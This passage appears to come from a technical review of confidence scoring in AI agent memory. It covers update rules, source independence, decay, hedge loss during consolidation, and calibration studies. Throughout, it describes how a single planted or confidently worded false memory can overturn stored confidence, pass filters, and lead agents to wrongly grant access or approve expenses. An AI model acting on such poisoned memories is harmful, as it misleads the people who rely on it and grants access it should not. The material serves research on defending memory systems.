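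The rule also makes it surprisingly easy for a new value to overtake an established one. Nous assigns a value it has never seen a small fixed probability, 0.01 in the paper's worked case, however many statements support the existing value. The odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of PostgreSQL therefore fall to about 100 to 1 when MongoDB first appears. By the formula, two claims for MongoDB with r = 0.96, the reliability that Nous gave to authoritative wording, would then raise its probability to about 85%.

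All this depends on r differing between statements. Singh notes that if every statement gets the same r, the rule only favours repeated or recent values, and on ordinary conversations it did no better than keeping the newest value.

**The Noisy-OR rule.** BeliefMem treats each observation as a separate chance to establish a claim, so that the claim fails only if every observation fails. For observations with strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, confidence is:

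1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three observations at 0.5 give a confidence of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Confidence rises faster with BeliefMem's actual settings because the first value is at least 0.7. Three observations at 0.7 give about 0.97, and a fourth reaches the system's upper limit of 0.99.

This formula can only raise confidence, so BeliefMem needs a penalty for contradictions. When an observation gives a different value for the same attribute, the old value's confidence drops to 0.25, whatever it was before. One planted statement in favour of MongoDB would therefore lower PostgreSQL from 0.99 to 0.25, while MongoDB would start at 0.7 or more. The next statement in favour of PostgreSQL would reverse their positions. BeliefMem keeps the earlier scores as history, but the current scores depend largely on the most recent statement.

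The table shows how confidence grows as statements agree. The Bayesian columns assume two values with even starting odds.

| Agreeing statements | Bayesian, r = 0.9 | Bayesian, r = 0.5 | Noisy-OR, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.500 | 0.938 |

An input of 0.5 means "no information" under the first rule and "moderate support" under the second, so stored reliabilities would change meaning if a developer moved them from one system to the other.

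### When repetition is not evidence

Both rules multiply one factor per statement, which is correct only if the statements are independent. Statements are independent if, once the true value is fixed, an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Statements from four engineers who each look at the live server are close to independent. Four copies of one web page share any error in it, so their correct odds are 9 to 1, the same as for a single statement.

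Partial copying matters almost as much. Suppose there is an even chance that the second statement repeats the first. The second will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the first is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is wrong. The second statement should multiply the odds that the first is right by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9.

Agents can produce such copies themselves by reading the same page during several tasks, or by storing a record of a session in which they relied on an earlier memory. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that three agents that share a model family, document collection or upstream tool may provide much less information than one would expect from three separate messages.

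*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured the effect in 300 simulated cases with 16 reports each. When all 16 reports came from one original source, a method that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that tracked their origin. When each report had its own independent source, assuming independence no longer lowered this rate.

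In agent memory, the error is storing a claim because several agents repeat it. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) built an artificial benchmark with copied, outdated and hostile claims, and 60% of the memories admitted by simply counting statements were wrong. Counting also admitted all 120 candidates from real agent records, although human reviewers judged 44% of them unsafe to store automatically. The reviewers required independent or verified support, so some of those 44% may have been true. Counting distinct sources instead of statements reduced the unsafe share only to 40%.

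Qi and colleagues propose a policy, GovMem, that groups statements with a common source, prompt, tool or earlier event before counting them, and also searches for counterevidence. It admitted 31 of the 120 candidates, one of them unsafe, but it sent 83 to a human reviewer and admitted fewer than half of the good candidates. A simpler rule sent every candidate whose support was not independent to a reviewer. It had almost the same error rate, needed fewer reviews and admitted 88% of the good candidates.

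The results were worse outside the team's own project. The reviewers ultimately decided that none of the 133 candidates from public records of coding agents was safe to store automatically, although 11 had passed GovMem's verification step. Many were routine test output or notes about a single debugging session.

Other designs keep one report from each related group or limit how often a report circulates, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Telling a model which reports share a source is less dependable, since it can also make the model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) objects that filtering by similarity or origin doesn't estimate the effective number of independent sources.

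### Feedback from use

A system can also adjust confidence based on what happens when an agent uses a memory, which adds information from outside the text. If the agent writes a MongoDB backup script and it fails on the live server, the failure is evidence against the planted entry.

The difficulty is deciding which memory should get credit or blame for a result. An agent might retrieve the MongoDB entry while drafting a status email that never mentions databases. If the email turns out well, a crude feedback rule would raise the entry's confidence. To avoid this, *MEMOIR* (2026) estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed after the answer is given, and stores an importance value and a retrieval count with each one. When it merges memories, the new entry inherits their credit only if a judge finds that the entry preserves the evidence behind that credit.

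An agent also has to use a memory to get feedback on it. Liao and colleagues describe an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few temporary timeouts. It stops calling the service, so it never gets the successful response that would correct the memory. MEMOIR counters this by deliberately trying entries that have rarely been retrieved. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system that raises its confidence in general knowledge when newly learned policies support that knowledge, and lowers it when later evidence contradicts it. The system keeps low-confidence items in the store but excludes them from normal retrieval until more support appears.

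### Decay with age

Time decay lowers an entry's score as it gets older. A-MAC's recency term is e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of hours since someone mentioned the information, so it halves about every 69 hours. Nous moves its probabilities towards an even split:

p_t = λ^t × p₀ + (1 − λ^t) / n

Here p₀ is the original probability, n is the number of possible values, and λ is a retention factor between 0 and 1. With two possible values and λ = 0.99 per day, an initial probability of 0.99 falls to 0.86 after 30 days and 0.70 after 90. Singh's main benchmark never triggered this decay, so it did not test whether the rule works.

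In BeliefMem, an entry's age affects its ranking but not its stored confidence. The system multiplies the entry's relevance by λ for every step since its last update. It is unclear whether this decay helps. Average success in ALFWorld was 59.9% with strong decay and 60.6% with no decay (λ = 1). A separate run with the decay term removed should have been equivalent to λ = 1 but gave 59.8%, so the differences are within the noise of the test.

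Decay tracks staleness, the chance that a fact has changed since somebody recorded it. Even as a measure of staleness it is rough, because a person's birthplace never changes, while a server's status may change within minutes. Nous can use a different decay rate (λ) for each attribute, which helps if somebody knows the right rates.

Decay lowers an entry's score with age, whether or not the entry was true when written. If the true and the planted database entries start with the same score on the same day, their scores fall at the same rate. If the planted entry is newer, its score will have fallen less. In systems that restart decay at each update, repeating a false claim also delays the fall in its score.

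Facts can also change without any sign in the memory store. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) examines cases where the user's request and the stored record look the same whether the record is valid or outdated, so the agent can tell only from the results of using the record.

*PACMI* (2026) changes a memory's status in response to new evidence rather than age. It keeps a graph of which memories support which conclusions. If an engineer reports a move from PostgreSQL to MongoDB, the system marks the PostgreSQL entry as superseded, flags conclusions based on it for verification, and keeps past decisions only as history. Unrelated memories stay active however old they are. A planted report could trigger the same changes if the system accepted it as genuine.

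### What Mubit and Mem0 expose

Mubit returns its stored confidence in a field called "knowledge_confidence", next to the retrieval score. The value combines several of the methods above, using recorded task outcomes, recency and how widely the lesson applies. An organisation-wide lesson gets more weight than one from a single run, and known contradictions lower the value. Mubit's documentation lists these inputs but gives no formula, so a developer can't work out how Mubit calculated a value of 0.7.

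The strongest input to confidence in Mubit is a flag called "verified_in_production". The developer's software sets it when recording that a lesson worked in a live system, which raises the entry's confidence and ranking. The flag is only as reliable as the code that sets it, and Mubit advises developers to reserve it for checks in a live system. Mubit also halves the ranking score of stale entries and leaves them out of answers about the present.

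Mem0 has no built-in numeric field for confidence, according to *AI Memory Confidence Score* (Dutt, 2026), published on the company's website. The score in its search results measures relevance. Developers can write plain-language instructions about what Mem0 should store. In Dutt's example, the instructions allow reports of test failures to be stored only if they name an action and its outcome, so "Tests have been flaky lately" is not stored. Because this kind of filter selects for specific statements, a planted claim could pass it by being specific.

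Developers can add a confidence score to an entry's metadata. Dutt stores a lesson with a confidence of 0.3 and an evidence count of 1, then changes these to 0.85 and 3 after two more sessions. The example code hard-codes all four numbers, so the developer has to supply the update rule. Mem0's search filters can't test whether a number exceeds a limit, so the developer's own code applies the threshold of 0.7 after the search.

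## How the wording of a stored memory changes what the agent does

A memory stored without a confidence score can still sound certain, because consolidation may have removed the doubt from its wording, as it could with the engineer's hedged remark about Postgres. If agents respond to how sure a sentence sounds, the model that writes the memories also affects how much agents trust them.

### How a remark becomes a dated fact

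Suppose a session record includes the line "a user mentioned Alice was promoted last week". The prompts used to extract memories from such records often require short facts that make sense on their own. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a design for agent memory, uses a prompt that instructs the model to ignore vague chat, replace pronouns with names, merge fragments into complete facts and convert phrases such as "last week" into exact dates using the conversation's timestamp.

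A model that follows these rules keeps the promotion, because a later task might need it. It drops "a user mentioned", which adds nothing about Alice, and works out the date. *Manufactured Confidence*, by independent researcher Alex Kwon, reports tests in which Mem0 turned a passing remark of this kind into "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Each change makes the store shorter or clearer, but together they make the remark read like a personnel record, with a date that suggests somebody looked it up.

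Kwon gave such remarks to Mem0, to the similar product LangMem, and to a control store that saves every message word for word. Mem0 and LangMem rewrote them as plain facts 100% of the time, and the control did so 0% of the time. An entry counted as rewritten if it stated Alice's clearance without any word from a list of words that show who said so. The control put "user:" in front of each message, and that label was on the list, so the control was bound to score 0%. None of the remarks contained a hedge such as "maybe" or "I think", so the test measured how often the store left out the speaker and gives little evidence about how often it left out doubt. When GPT-4o mini did the extraction instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mem0 left out the speaker in only two of five cases.

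In later tests, Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave an unmodified copy of Mem0 ten remarks that really were hedged. Mem0 stored nothing for two, and an automatic checker flagged five of the other eight for losing a qualification. One remark began "Rumor has it" and gave no date for Alice's new access, but the stored version began "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The checker also wrongly flagged one of five confident control remarks, so five out of eight is only a rough figure.

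Some memory systems handle certain hedges better than other hedges. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also tested Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph. Zep didn't turn "probably an admin" into a flat fact for any of the 12 test subjects, but it turned a "rumor has it" claim into one for 11 of them.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on a larger scale in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation records. Both records in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came from a source the user had not endorsed, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. Zhan and colleagues then tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real products, with seven models.

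In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unendorsed claims became memories that implied more authority than their source had. This happened to 17.8% of the claims on average, ranging from 5% with GPT-5.5 to 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average is fairly low mainly because the models stored only 26% of the claims. About two thirds of the stored claims implied more authority than their source had.

How often memories lose expressions of doubt also depends on the kind of text. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon sorted bad memories by what had gone wrong. Of 20 that came from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or some other limit on the claim. Of 29 from real business email, only two had, and the other 27 were simply wrong or invented. Kwon was the only labeller and, when relabelling 40 items, gave the same label 70% of the time.

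Research on summaries has found similar effects. According to *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summarising Japanese video transcripts mostly removed conversational hedges and left formal ones relatively more prominent. An engineer's chat message is likely to contain conversational hedges. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that model-written summaries were twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions.

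### The same claim in seven wordings

Kwon built two decision tasks to find out what agents do with such memories. In the access-control task, resources have four levels, from viewer through editor and admin to owner. The agent grants or denies each request, or escalates if it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin. In the budget task, the agent approves expenses against the remaining budget, which its memory overstates.

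Kwon tested five models as the agent and put the memory directly into the prompt, so that only its wording changed. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access, out of 72 requests per cell.

| Wording of the false memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
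| Attributed: "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged authority: "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Hedged: "probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Hedged: "rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedged and attributed: "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% repeats because all five models treated Alice as an admin and so made the same mistakes. The figure depends on the mix of requests and doesn't measure how gullible the models are. When Kwon tested three of the models at each clearance level separately, they granted editor and admin requests and refused only owner requests, which a real admin couldn't make either. The hedged rows are more informative, and they show that the same false claim had far less effect when it was worded as uncertain.

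Some expressions of doubt did not stop the models from granting access. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models, which still granted 81% of requests, and Llama granted 68%. The models' stated reasons suggest two different failures. In 19 grants each, GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 and granted access anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, granted an average of 5% of requests across three hearsay phrasings, so the weakness may shrink as models improve.

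Confident wording can also cause wrongful refusals. Kwon tested three models on the reverse case, in which Alice was an admin but her memory entry called her a viewer. When the entry stated this flatly, all three models refused every legitimate request. This rules out the simpler explanation that the models simply tend to grant access.

Hedges were less effective in the budget task. Every model wrongly approved 38% of expenses whether the inflated figure stood alone, came from a user or came with a forged source. The word "probably" lowered Sonnet's rate only to 33% and made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Saying that nobody had reconciled the figure lowered the rate to 5% or less for all five models.

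Kwon ran these tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word. The percentages come from a few dozen constructed cases per wording, so they don't estimate how often a deployed agent would make the mistake.

If a stored memory loses its hedge, the retrieval score can't show that the claim was uncertain. In the embedding model that Kwon used with Mem0, "probably an admin" had a similarity of 0.91 to the unhedged claim, about the same as a confident paraphrase (0.90), and even "not an admin" scored 0.78.

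### When a true fact goes out of date

The same problem can arise without an attacker. Kwon wrote sessions in which somebody mentions early on that Alice is an admin, the conversation moves on, and her clearance later drops to viewer. When the session included that change, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded it, and an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products still had her stored as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

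Mem0's entry included the approximate date of the promotion, so Kwon's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age isn't quite right. The date didn't help, though, because it couldn't show that somebody later reversed the promotion. LangMem stored "last week" without a date, which becomes misleading as the entry gets older.

Keeping the speaker's tone would help in such cases only if the speaker had sounded unsure. Keeping the evidence behind a claim gives the agent more information to use. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), an earlier paper by Kwon, reports that models tend to repeat a wrong conclusion when their memory has kept it without its basis, and decline to answer when their memory is empty. Wang and colleagues point out that if the system doesn't save an entry's origin when it writes the entry, a later check can examine only the text.

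### "Unverified" labels and instructions to distrust

One remedy is to mark doubtful memories as unverified. Kwon tested this in access control, using false memories written by hand and others that Mem0 had stored. Without the label, every model wrongly granted 77% of requests with the handwritten memories and 72% with the Mem0 memories, again because of the mix of requests. The last column shows how much the label worsened results when the memory was correct.

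| Model | Wrong grants with label, handwritten memory | Wrong grants with label, Mem0 memory | Needless escalations with label, correct memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 52% | 42% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 46% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 32% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 34% | 0% |

The label had no effect on GPT-4o mini in the first test but more than halved its wrong grants in the second. Sonnet went from the best result to the worst. So the label's effect depends on the text around it as well as on the model.

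According to Kwon, an agent can ignore a label beside a confident sentence and still act on the claim, whereas adding "probably" changes the claim itself. This explanation fits many of the results, but the study doesn't isolate the effect. GPT-4o mini ignored a note that the clearance was "recorded earlier, not reconciled", yet granted nothing when the memory described it as "recorded but never verified". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but the tests that used them also differed in other ways.

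The label's effect also depends on how the agent has to use the memory. When the task was to add numbers to a running total, the label had no effect, because the agent could do the sum without deciding whether the starting figure was right.

An instruction worked much more consistently than a label. Kwon told agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with correct memories, the agents escalated all of those requests too.

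They had little choice, because the memory was the only evidence of Alice's clearance. Every decision depended on it, and the instruction was the same whether the memory was true or false. An operator might accept that for a rare and dangerous action, where a person can review each request, but for routine requests it makes the memory practically useless.

### Adding a reliable directory

Kwon then gave the agent a second source, an identity directory that listed Alice as a viewer while the memory entry still listed her as an admin. In the instructions, Kwon described the directory as authoritative and told the agent to check the memory against it. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama each made 30 decisions and got them all right without escalating any. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. According to Kwon, agents followed the directory even when the memory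 was worded flatly and came with no warning.

The agents had been told to rely on the directory, which was always right, so an agent that ignored its memory and copied the directory would also have had a perfect score. The test shows that a good second source can correct a bad memory, which is useful for an access system that already has such a directory. It doesn't show whether agents can work out which of two sources is better, or what they would do if the directory were also out of date.

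### Does the source matter?

Kwon concludes that agents obey confident phrasing and disregard the source. There is good evidence that they obey confident phrasing, but Kwon overstates how much they disregard the source. Attributing the flat claim to a user cut Haiku's wrong grants from 81% to 47%. When Kwon repeated some tests at temperature 0.7, which makes a model's choices more varied, attribution also cut GPT-4o mini's wrong grants from 67% to 40% of requests above Alice's clearance.

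The word-for-word store gives another reason for doubt. Sonnet granted nothing based on the store's entries, even though the planted remark contained no hedge. Their casual tone and the label showing that a user had written them set those entries apart. The other four models granted as much as with the rewritten versions.

Adding a forged authority to the claim made no difference. Every model already treated Alice as an admin when the memory stated the claim flatly, so a more impressive source could not increase the effect.

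Source labels have a clearer effect when two claims conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing. The tables looked alike, so tone couldn't affect the choice. All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without, and 11 preferred claims from both government agencies and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Kwon's main tests gave the agent only one claim, so it never had to choose between sources.

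In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), the decisive cue was a different kind of authoritative style, detail about methods and statistics. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. When the lone dissenter made a bare claim, the models picked that source as the most credible in 7 to 36% of cases. When the dissenter described a plausible method and added impossible statistics, they picked it in 76 to 100% of cases. Most of the models could spot at least some of these errors when shown the claim by itself.

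Pradhan and Goley also told the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and describe the result as blanket scepticism, much like the effect of Kwon's distrust instruction. On a scale where 1 means following the dissenter completely, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.39 and its reliance on valid ones by 0.18. GPT-5.4 was more selective, with falls of 0.22 and 0.04. Warnings don't always make a model equally suspicious of everything, especially when the model is told what to look for.

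These studies are consistent with Kwon's view that presentation can sway a model without making a claim any more accurate. They contradict the idea that source labels have no effect.

### Keeping the doubt in the entry

If consolidation removes doubt, a natural way to prevent this is to change the extraction prompt. Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. When the memory came from hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Confident, authoritative statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them correctly.

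Zhan and colleagues found a similar benefit across seven models. They first required the models to store each claim, and 55.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority they shouldn't have had. When they also asked the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the number of claims stored barely changed.

The format in which a memory records doubt affects whether the doubt survives when the system compresses its memories again. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets or in labelled fields. A model then compressed each claim, together with seven unrelated notes, into 25 or 12 words. Few real systems compress their notes that hard. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the entries with fields and 14% of those with brackets. With Claude Sonnet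 4.5, it survived in 56% and 41%. A repeat with 60 new claims on Haiku, planned in advance, gave almost the same difference. The fields did worst when two sources disagreed, because there was room for only one.

A second model asked to check stored entries can miss many misleading ones. *FACTWASH* includes 20 real entries that Kwon considered misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. The entries they missed often passed because the main fact was still there. A checker based mainly on word lists caught 19, although about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. On deliberately unusual phrasings, however, Haiku caught 92% and the word-list checker caught 58%.

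If an attacker plants a false claim in confident language, an extractor prompted to preserve the speaker's tone will store it in confident language too. The agents in Kwon's tests acted on such claims.

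## Whether the scores predict correctness when nobody is attacking

Most entries in an agent's memory come from people who aren't trying to deceive it. Some are still wrong because a person misremembered a detail, a model garbled one during consolidation, or the fact has since changed. Researchers can test whether the wrong entries get lower confidence scores than the correct ones.

Testing this requires a definition of "correct". Ideally, researchers would check whether the memory is true, but most check whether the agent's final answer is right, which is easier. The two can differ a lot. For *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), Toma, de Kernier and colleagues wrote 30 histories of a changing fact, such as a customer's move from PostgreSQL to Amazon's Aurora database, and fed them to a memory system. They graded both the stored memories and the answers an agent gave from them. On average, the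 memories scored 61% and the answers 49%. In 21% of cases, one passed and the other failed.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches how often entries are correct. To check this, researchers sort entries into bins by score, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, and calculate each bin's average score and its share of correct entries. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the score is calibrated and below it if the score is overconfident.

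Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average score in b|

Here n_b is the number of entries in bin b, and N is the total number of entries. ECE is the average gap between score and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of entries in each bin. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct entries above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of correct entries that pass against the share of incorrect entries that pass. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct entry scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, incorrect entries tend to score higher.

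Suppose a store holds ten entries, seven true and three false. One system gives every entry a score of 0.70, and another gives the true entries 0.95 and the false ones 0.85.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every entry | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 if true, 0.85 if false | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

The first score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose between entries because it is the same for all of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant score that equals the overall accuracy. The second score ranks every true entry above every false one, but it rates the false ones as 85% likely to be true. With a threshold of 0.7, all ten entries pass under either system. A developer who checked some entries by hand could fix the second system by raising the threshold to 0.9, but no threshold would separate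 true entries from false ones in the first.

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a true entry counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, but here the useless score does slightly better on it. According to *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), researchers therefore often report how much a Brier score improves on a reference value.

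### Close matches and right answers

*The Geometry of Agent Memory* (Zhechev, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a close match between a question and a stored memory predicts a correct answer. Five memory systems were tested on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, with GPT-4o writing and grading the answers. This gave 2,367 graded answers to 500 questions. The similarity between the question and the nearest memory had an AUROC of 0.603, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer would have a closer match than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time.

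More elaborate measurements helped only a little. Zhechev and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 of them, including the distance to the five nearest memories and how closely the memories matched the original conversation. Its AUROC was 0.640. A classifier that used only the question's type, length and embedding did slightly better, at 0.655. Adding the 25 measurements to a classifier that already used the question and the name of the memory system raised its AUROC from 0.679 to 0.681, which could easily be chance.

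The closeness of the match was least informative for facts that had changed during the conversation. The systems got 21% of these questions wrong, and the nearest memory was about as close to the question when the answer was wrong (average cosine distance 0.454) as when it was right (0.456). Outdated entries that match the question as well as current ones would explain this, but Zhechev and colleagues didn't check which memories caused the errors.

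The AUROC of the 25 measurements was much higher, at 0.841, for questions about something the assistant had said in a single session, but the classifier had probably learned to recognise a weaker memory system. The name of the memory system alone gave an AUROC of 0.826. One system, which kept its record as a single summary, made 41 of the 73 errors on these questions, and the best system made none.

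Even a weak ranking can be useful to an agent that is allowed to decline questions. Keeping only the 30% of answers that the classifier rated highest raised accuracy from 73% to 84%. Zhechev and colleagues calculated this afterwards on the same benchmark. They didn't show that the classifier's ranking beats one based on the question and the system.

Relevance mattered far more in choosing which memories to show the model. GPT-4o mini answered 75% of questions correctly when given the 15 memories closest to the question, 11% when given 15 random memories from the same store, and 7% when given the 15 farthest.

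### Adding agreement and risk

The decision software built by Zhang and colleagues, which they call the Memory Decision Layer (MDL), adds two signals to relevance. Relevance is the highest cosine similarity between the question and any candidate memory. Agreement among the memories is:

R = s × (1 − φ)²

Here, s is the average similarity between pairs of relevant memories, and φ is the share of those pairs in which the two memories contradict each other. A memory counts as relevant if its similarity to the question is above 0.3. If fewer than two memories are relevant, R is 0.5.

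MDL detects contradictions by checking for negations, "yes" against "no", and pairs of opposites. "PostgreSQL" and "MongoDB" are not opposites, so MDL would probably miss the conflict between the two database entries. In the toy embedding, these entries have a similarity of 12/14, or 0.86. If no other memory were relevant, R would also be 0.86, and the contradiction would count as strong agreement. If MDL detected the conflict, R would fall to 0.

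The software sets task risk according to the question's subject, which it determines from the question's category or keywords. Health, law and finance get 0.85, and everyday subjects get 0.20. MDL subtracts this value from 1, so a riskier subject lowers the result.

It then combines the three signals, weighting relevance most heavily, to get a confidence C. The value α measures how closely the combined result's direction matches that of the relevance signal. The final confidence is C × (0.3 + 0.7α). The agent uses its memories fully when this value is highest, and uses them as a supplement or leaves them out when it is lower. Below the lowest threshold, MDL abstains and the agent declines to answer.

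Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 200 from HaluEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered every question without memories, with all the memories, and with MDL in control. Running each condition three times gave 3,600 records.

Each record's outcome determined whether the right decision was to use the memories or reject them. When the model had the memories, rejecting them was right if it gave a false answer, and using them was right if it didn't. The rule was reversed for records without memories.

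| Basis for the decision | Accuracy | Information about the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common decision | 58.1% | 0 bits |
| Relevance | 58.1% | 0.002 bits |
| Agreement | 58.1% | 0.012 bits |
| Task risk | 58.1% | 0.037 bits |
| All three, combined by MDL | 61.2% | 0.057 bits |
| All three, combined by a trained classifier | 64.6% | not reported separately |

A yes-or-no decision with a 58 to 42 split has about 0.98 bits of uncertainty. Relevance therefore removed about 0.2% of the uncertainty, and all three signals together removed about 6%. The most informative signal was task risk, which depends only on the question. Zhechev and colleagues likewise found that the question predicted errors slightly better than measurements of the memories did.

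The way the records were labelled may explain part of the low accuracy. If the model avoids a false answer to the same question both with and without memories, the right decision is "use them" in one record and "reject them" in the other. The three signals are the same in both records, so no method based on these signals can get both right.

The α value averaged 0.950 for correct decisions and 0.946 for incorrect ones. This difference is statistically significant but far too small to provide a useful threshold.

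### When memories raise or lower hallucination

Zhang and colleagues also counted false answers, which they call hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, adding all the memories made one model much worse and appeared to make another much better.

| Model | No memories | All memories | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23.0% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

For each question, the memory store was deliberately given both the reference correct answers and the reference incorrect ones, plus two unrelated entries. An ordinary store would rarely contain a false entry for every true one, so the 53.0% doesn't estimate how often memory misleads Gemma in normal use.

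DeepSeek's improvement comes largely from refusing to answer, which the scoring counts as safe. In a separate comparison on TruthfulQA, it refused 38% of questions without memories and 88% with all memories. False answers fell from 15.5% to 4.8% of all questions, but rose from 25% to 40% of the questions it answered. With MDL in control, it refused 87.7% of questions, and about 39% of its answers were false.

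MDL reduced false answers to high-risk TruthfulQA questions to zero on both models by abstaining. Gemma's rate with all the memories was 63.0%. Declining to answer a medical question is reasonable when the memories contradict each other. But an agent that always declined would also give no false answers, so the result doesn't show that MDL can identify a true memory.

The grading was also automatic. A program counted an answer as false if its embedding was similar enough to that of a reference incorrect answer, and closer to it than to that of any correct answer. Opposite statements can have similar embeddings, as Kwon's "admin" and "not an admin" did, so some of these grades are probably wrong.

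### When confident wording tracks the truth

A system could instead rely on how sure people sound. Singh tested this with Nous, which estimates a statement's reliability from its wording and uses that estimate in the Bayesian rule. The benchmark has 60 short scenarios. In each, the system reads several statements about something that may change, some of them false, and must then give the current value. Singh compared Nous with three other methods on the same statements: keeping the latest value, choosing the most frequent value, and having a language model read all the statements in order.

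| Type of scenario | Latest value | Most frequent value | Model reading everything | Nous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with noise | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Conflicting statements of different reliability | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Clean change | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| False statement sounds certain, true one hedged | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

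Across the first four types, Nous averages 100%, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for the model that reads everything. Its advantage comes entirely from the first two types. When a fact has simply changed, keeping the latest value works just as well.

In those four types, Singh wrote the true statements to sound confident and the false ones to sound doubtful. The 100% shows that Nous can use wording well when wording is a reliable guide, but not how often wording is reliable in real conversations. In the last type, Singh reversed the wording as a check, and Nous got every scenario wrong.

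Nous could still score higher overall if people usually sound sure when they are right. By Singh's figures, it would beat the model that reads everything if misleading confidence affected fewer than about 38% of cases, and it would beat keeping the latest value if the share were below about 44%. These are rough estimates, because the percentages are consistent with only 12 scenarios of each type, and real conversations would not have the same mix. Singh also tried subtler hedges such as "supposedly" and "last I checked", and Nous still scored 100% on the first four types. But Singh wrote those statements too, and says the most important next step is a test on real conversations.

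### How well language models estimate their own accuracy

Many memory systems, including BeliefMem, get their first confidence value from a language model. Most research on such estimates is about a model's confidence in its own answers, which is slightly different from rating a statement for storage. This research is still the best available guide to whether the scores predict correctness.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and graded them by Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy still did worse than a baseline for calibrated random answers.

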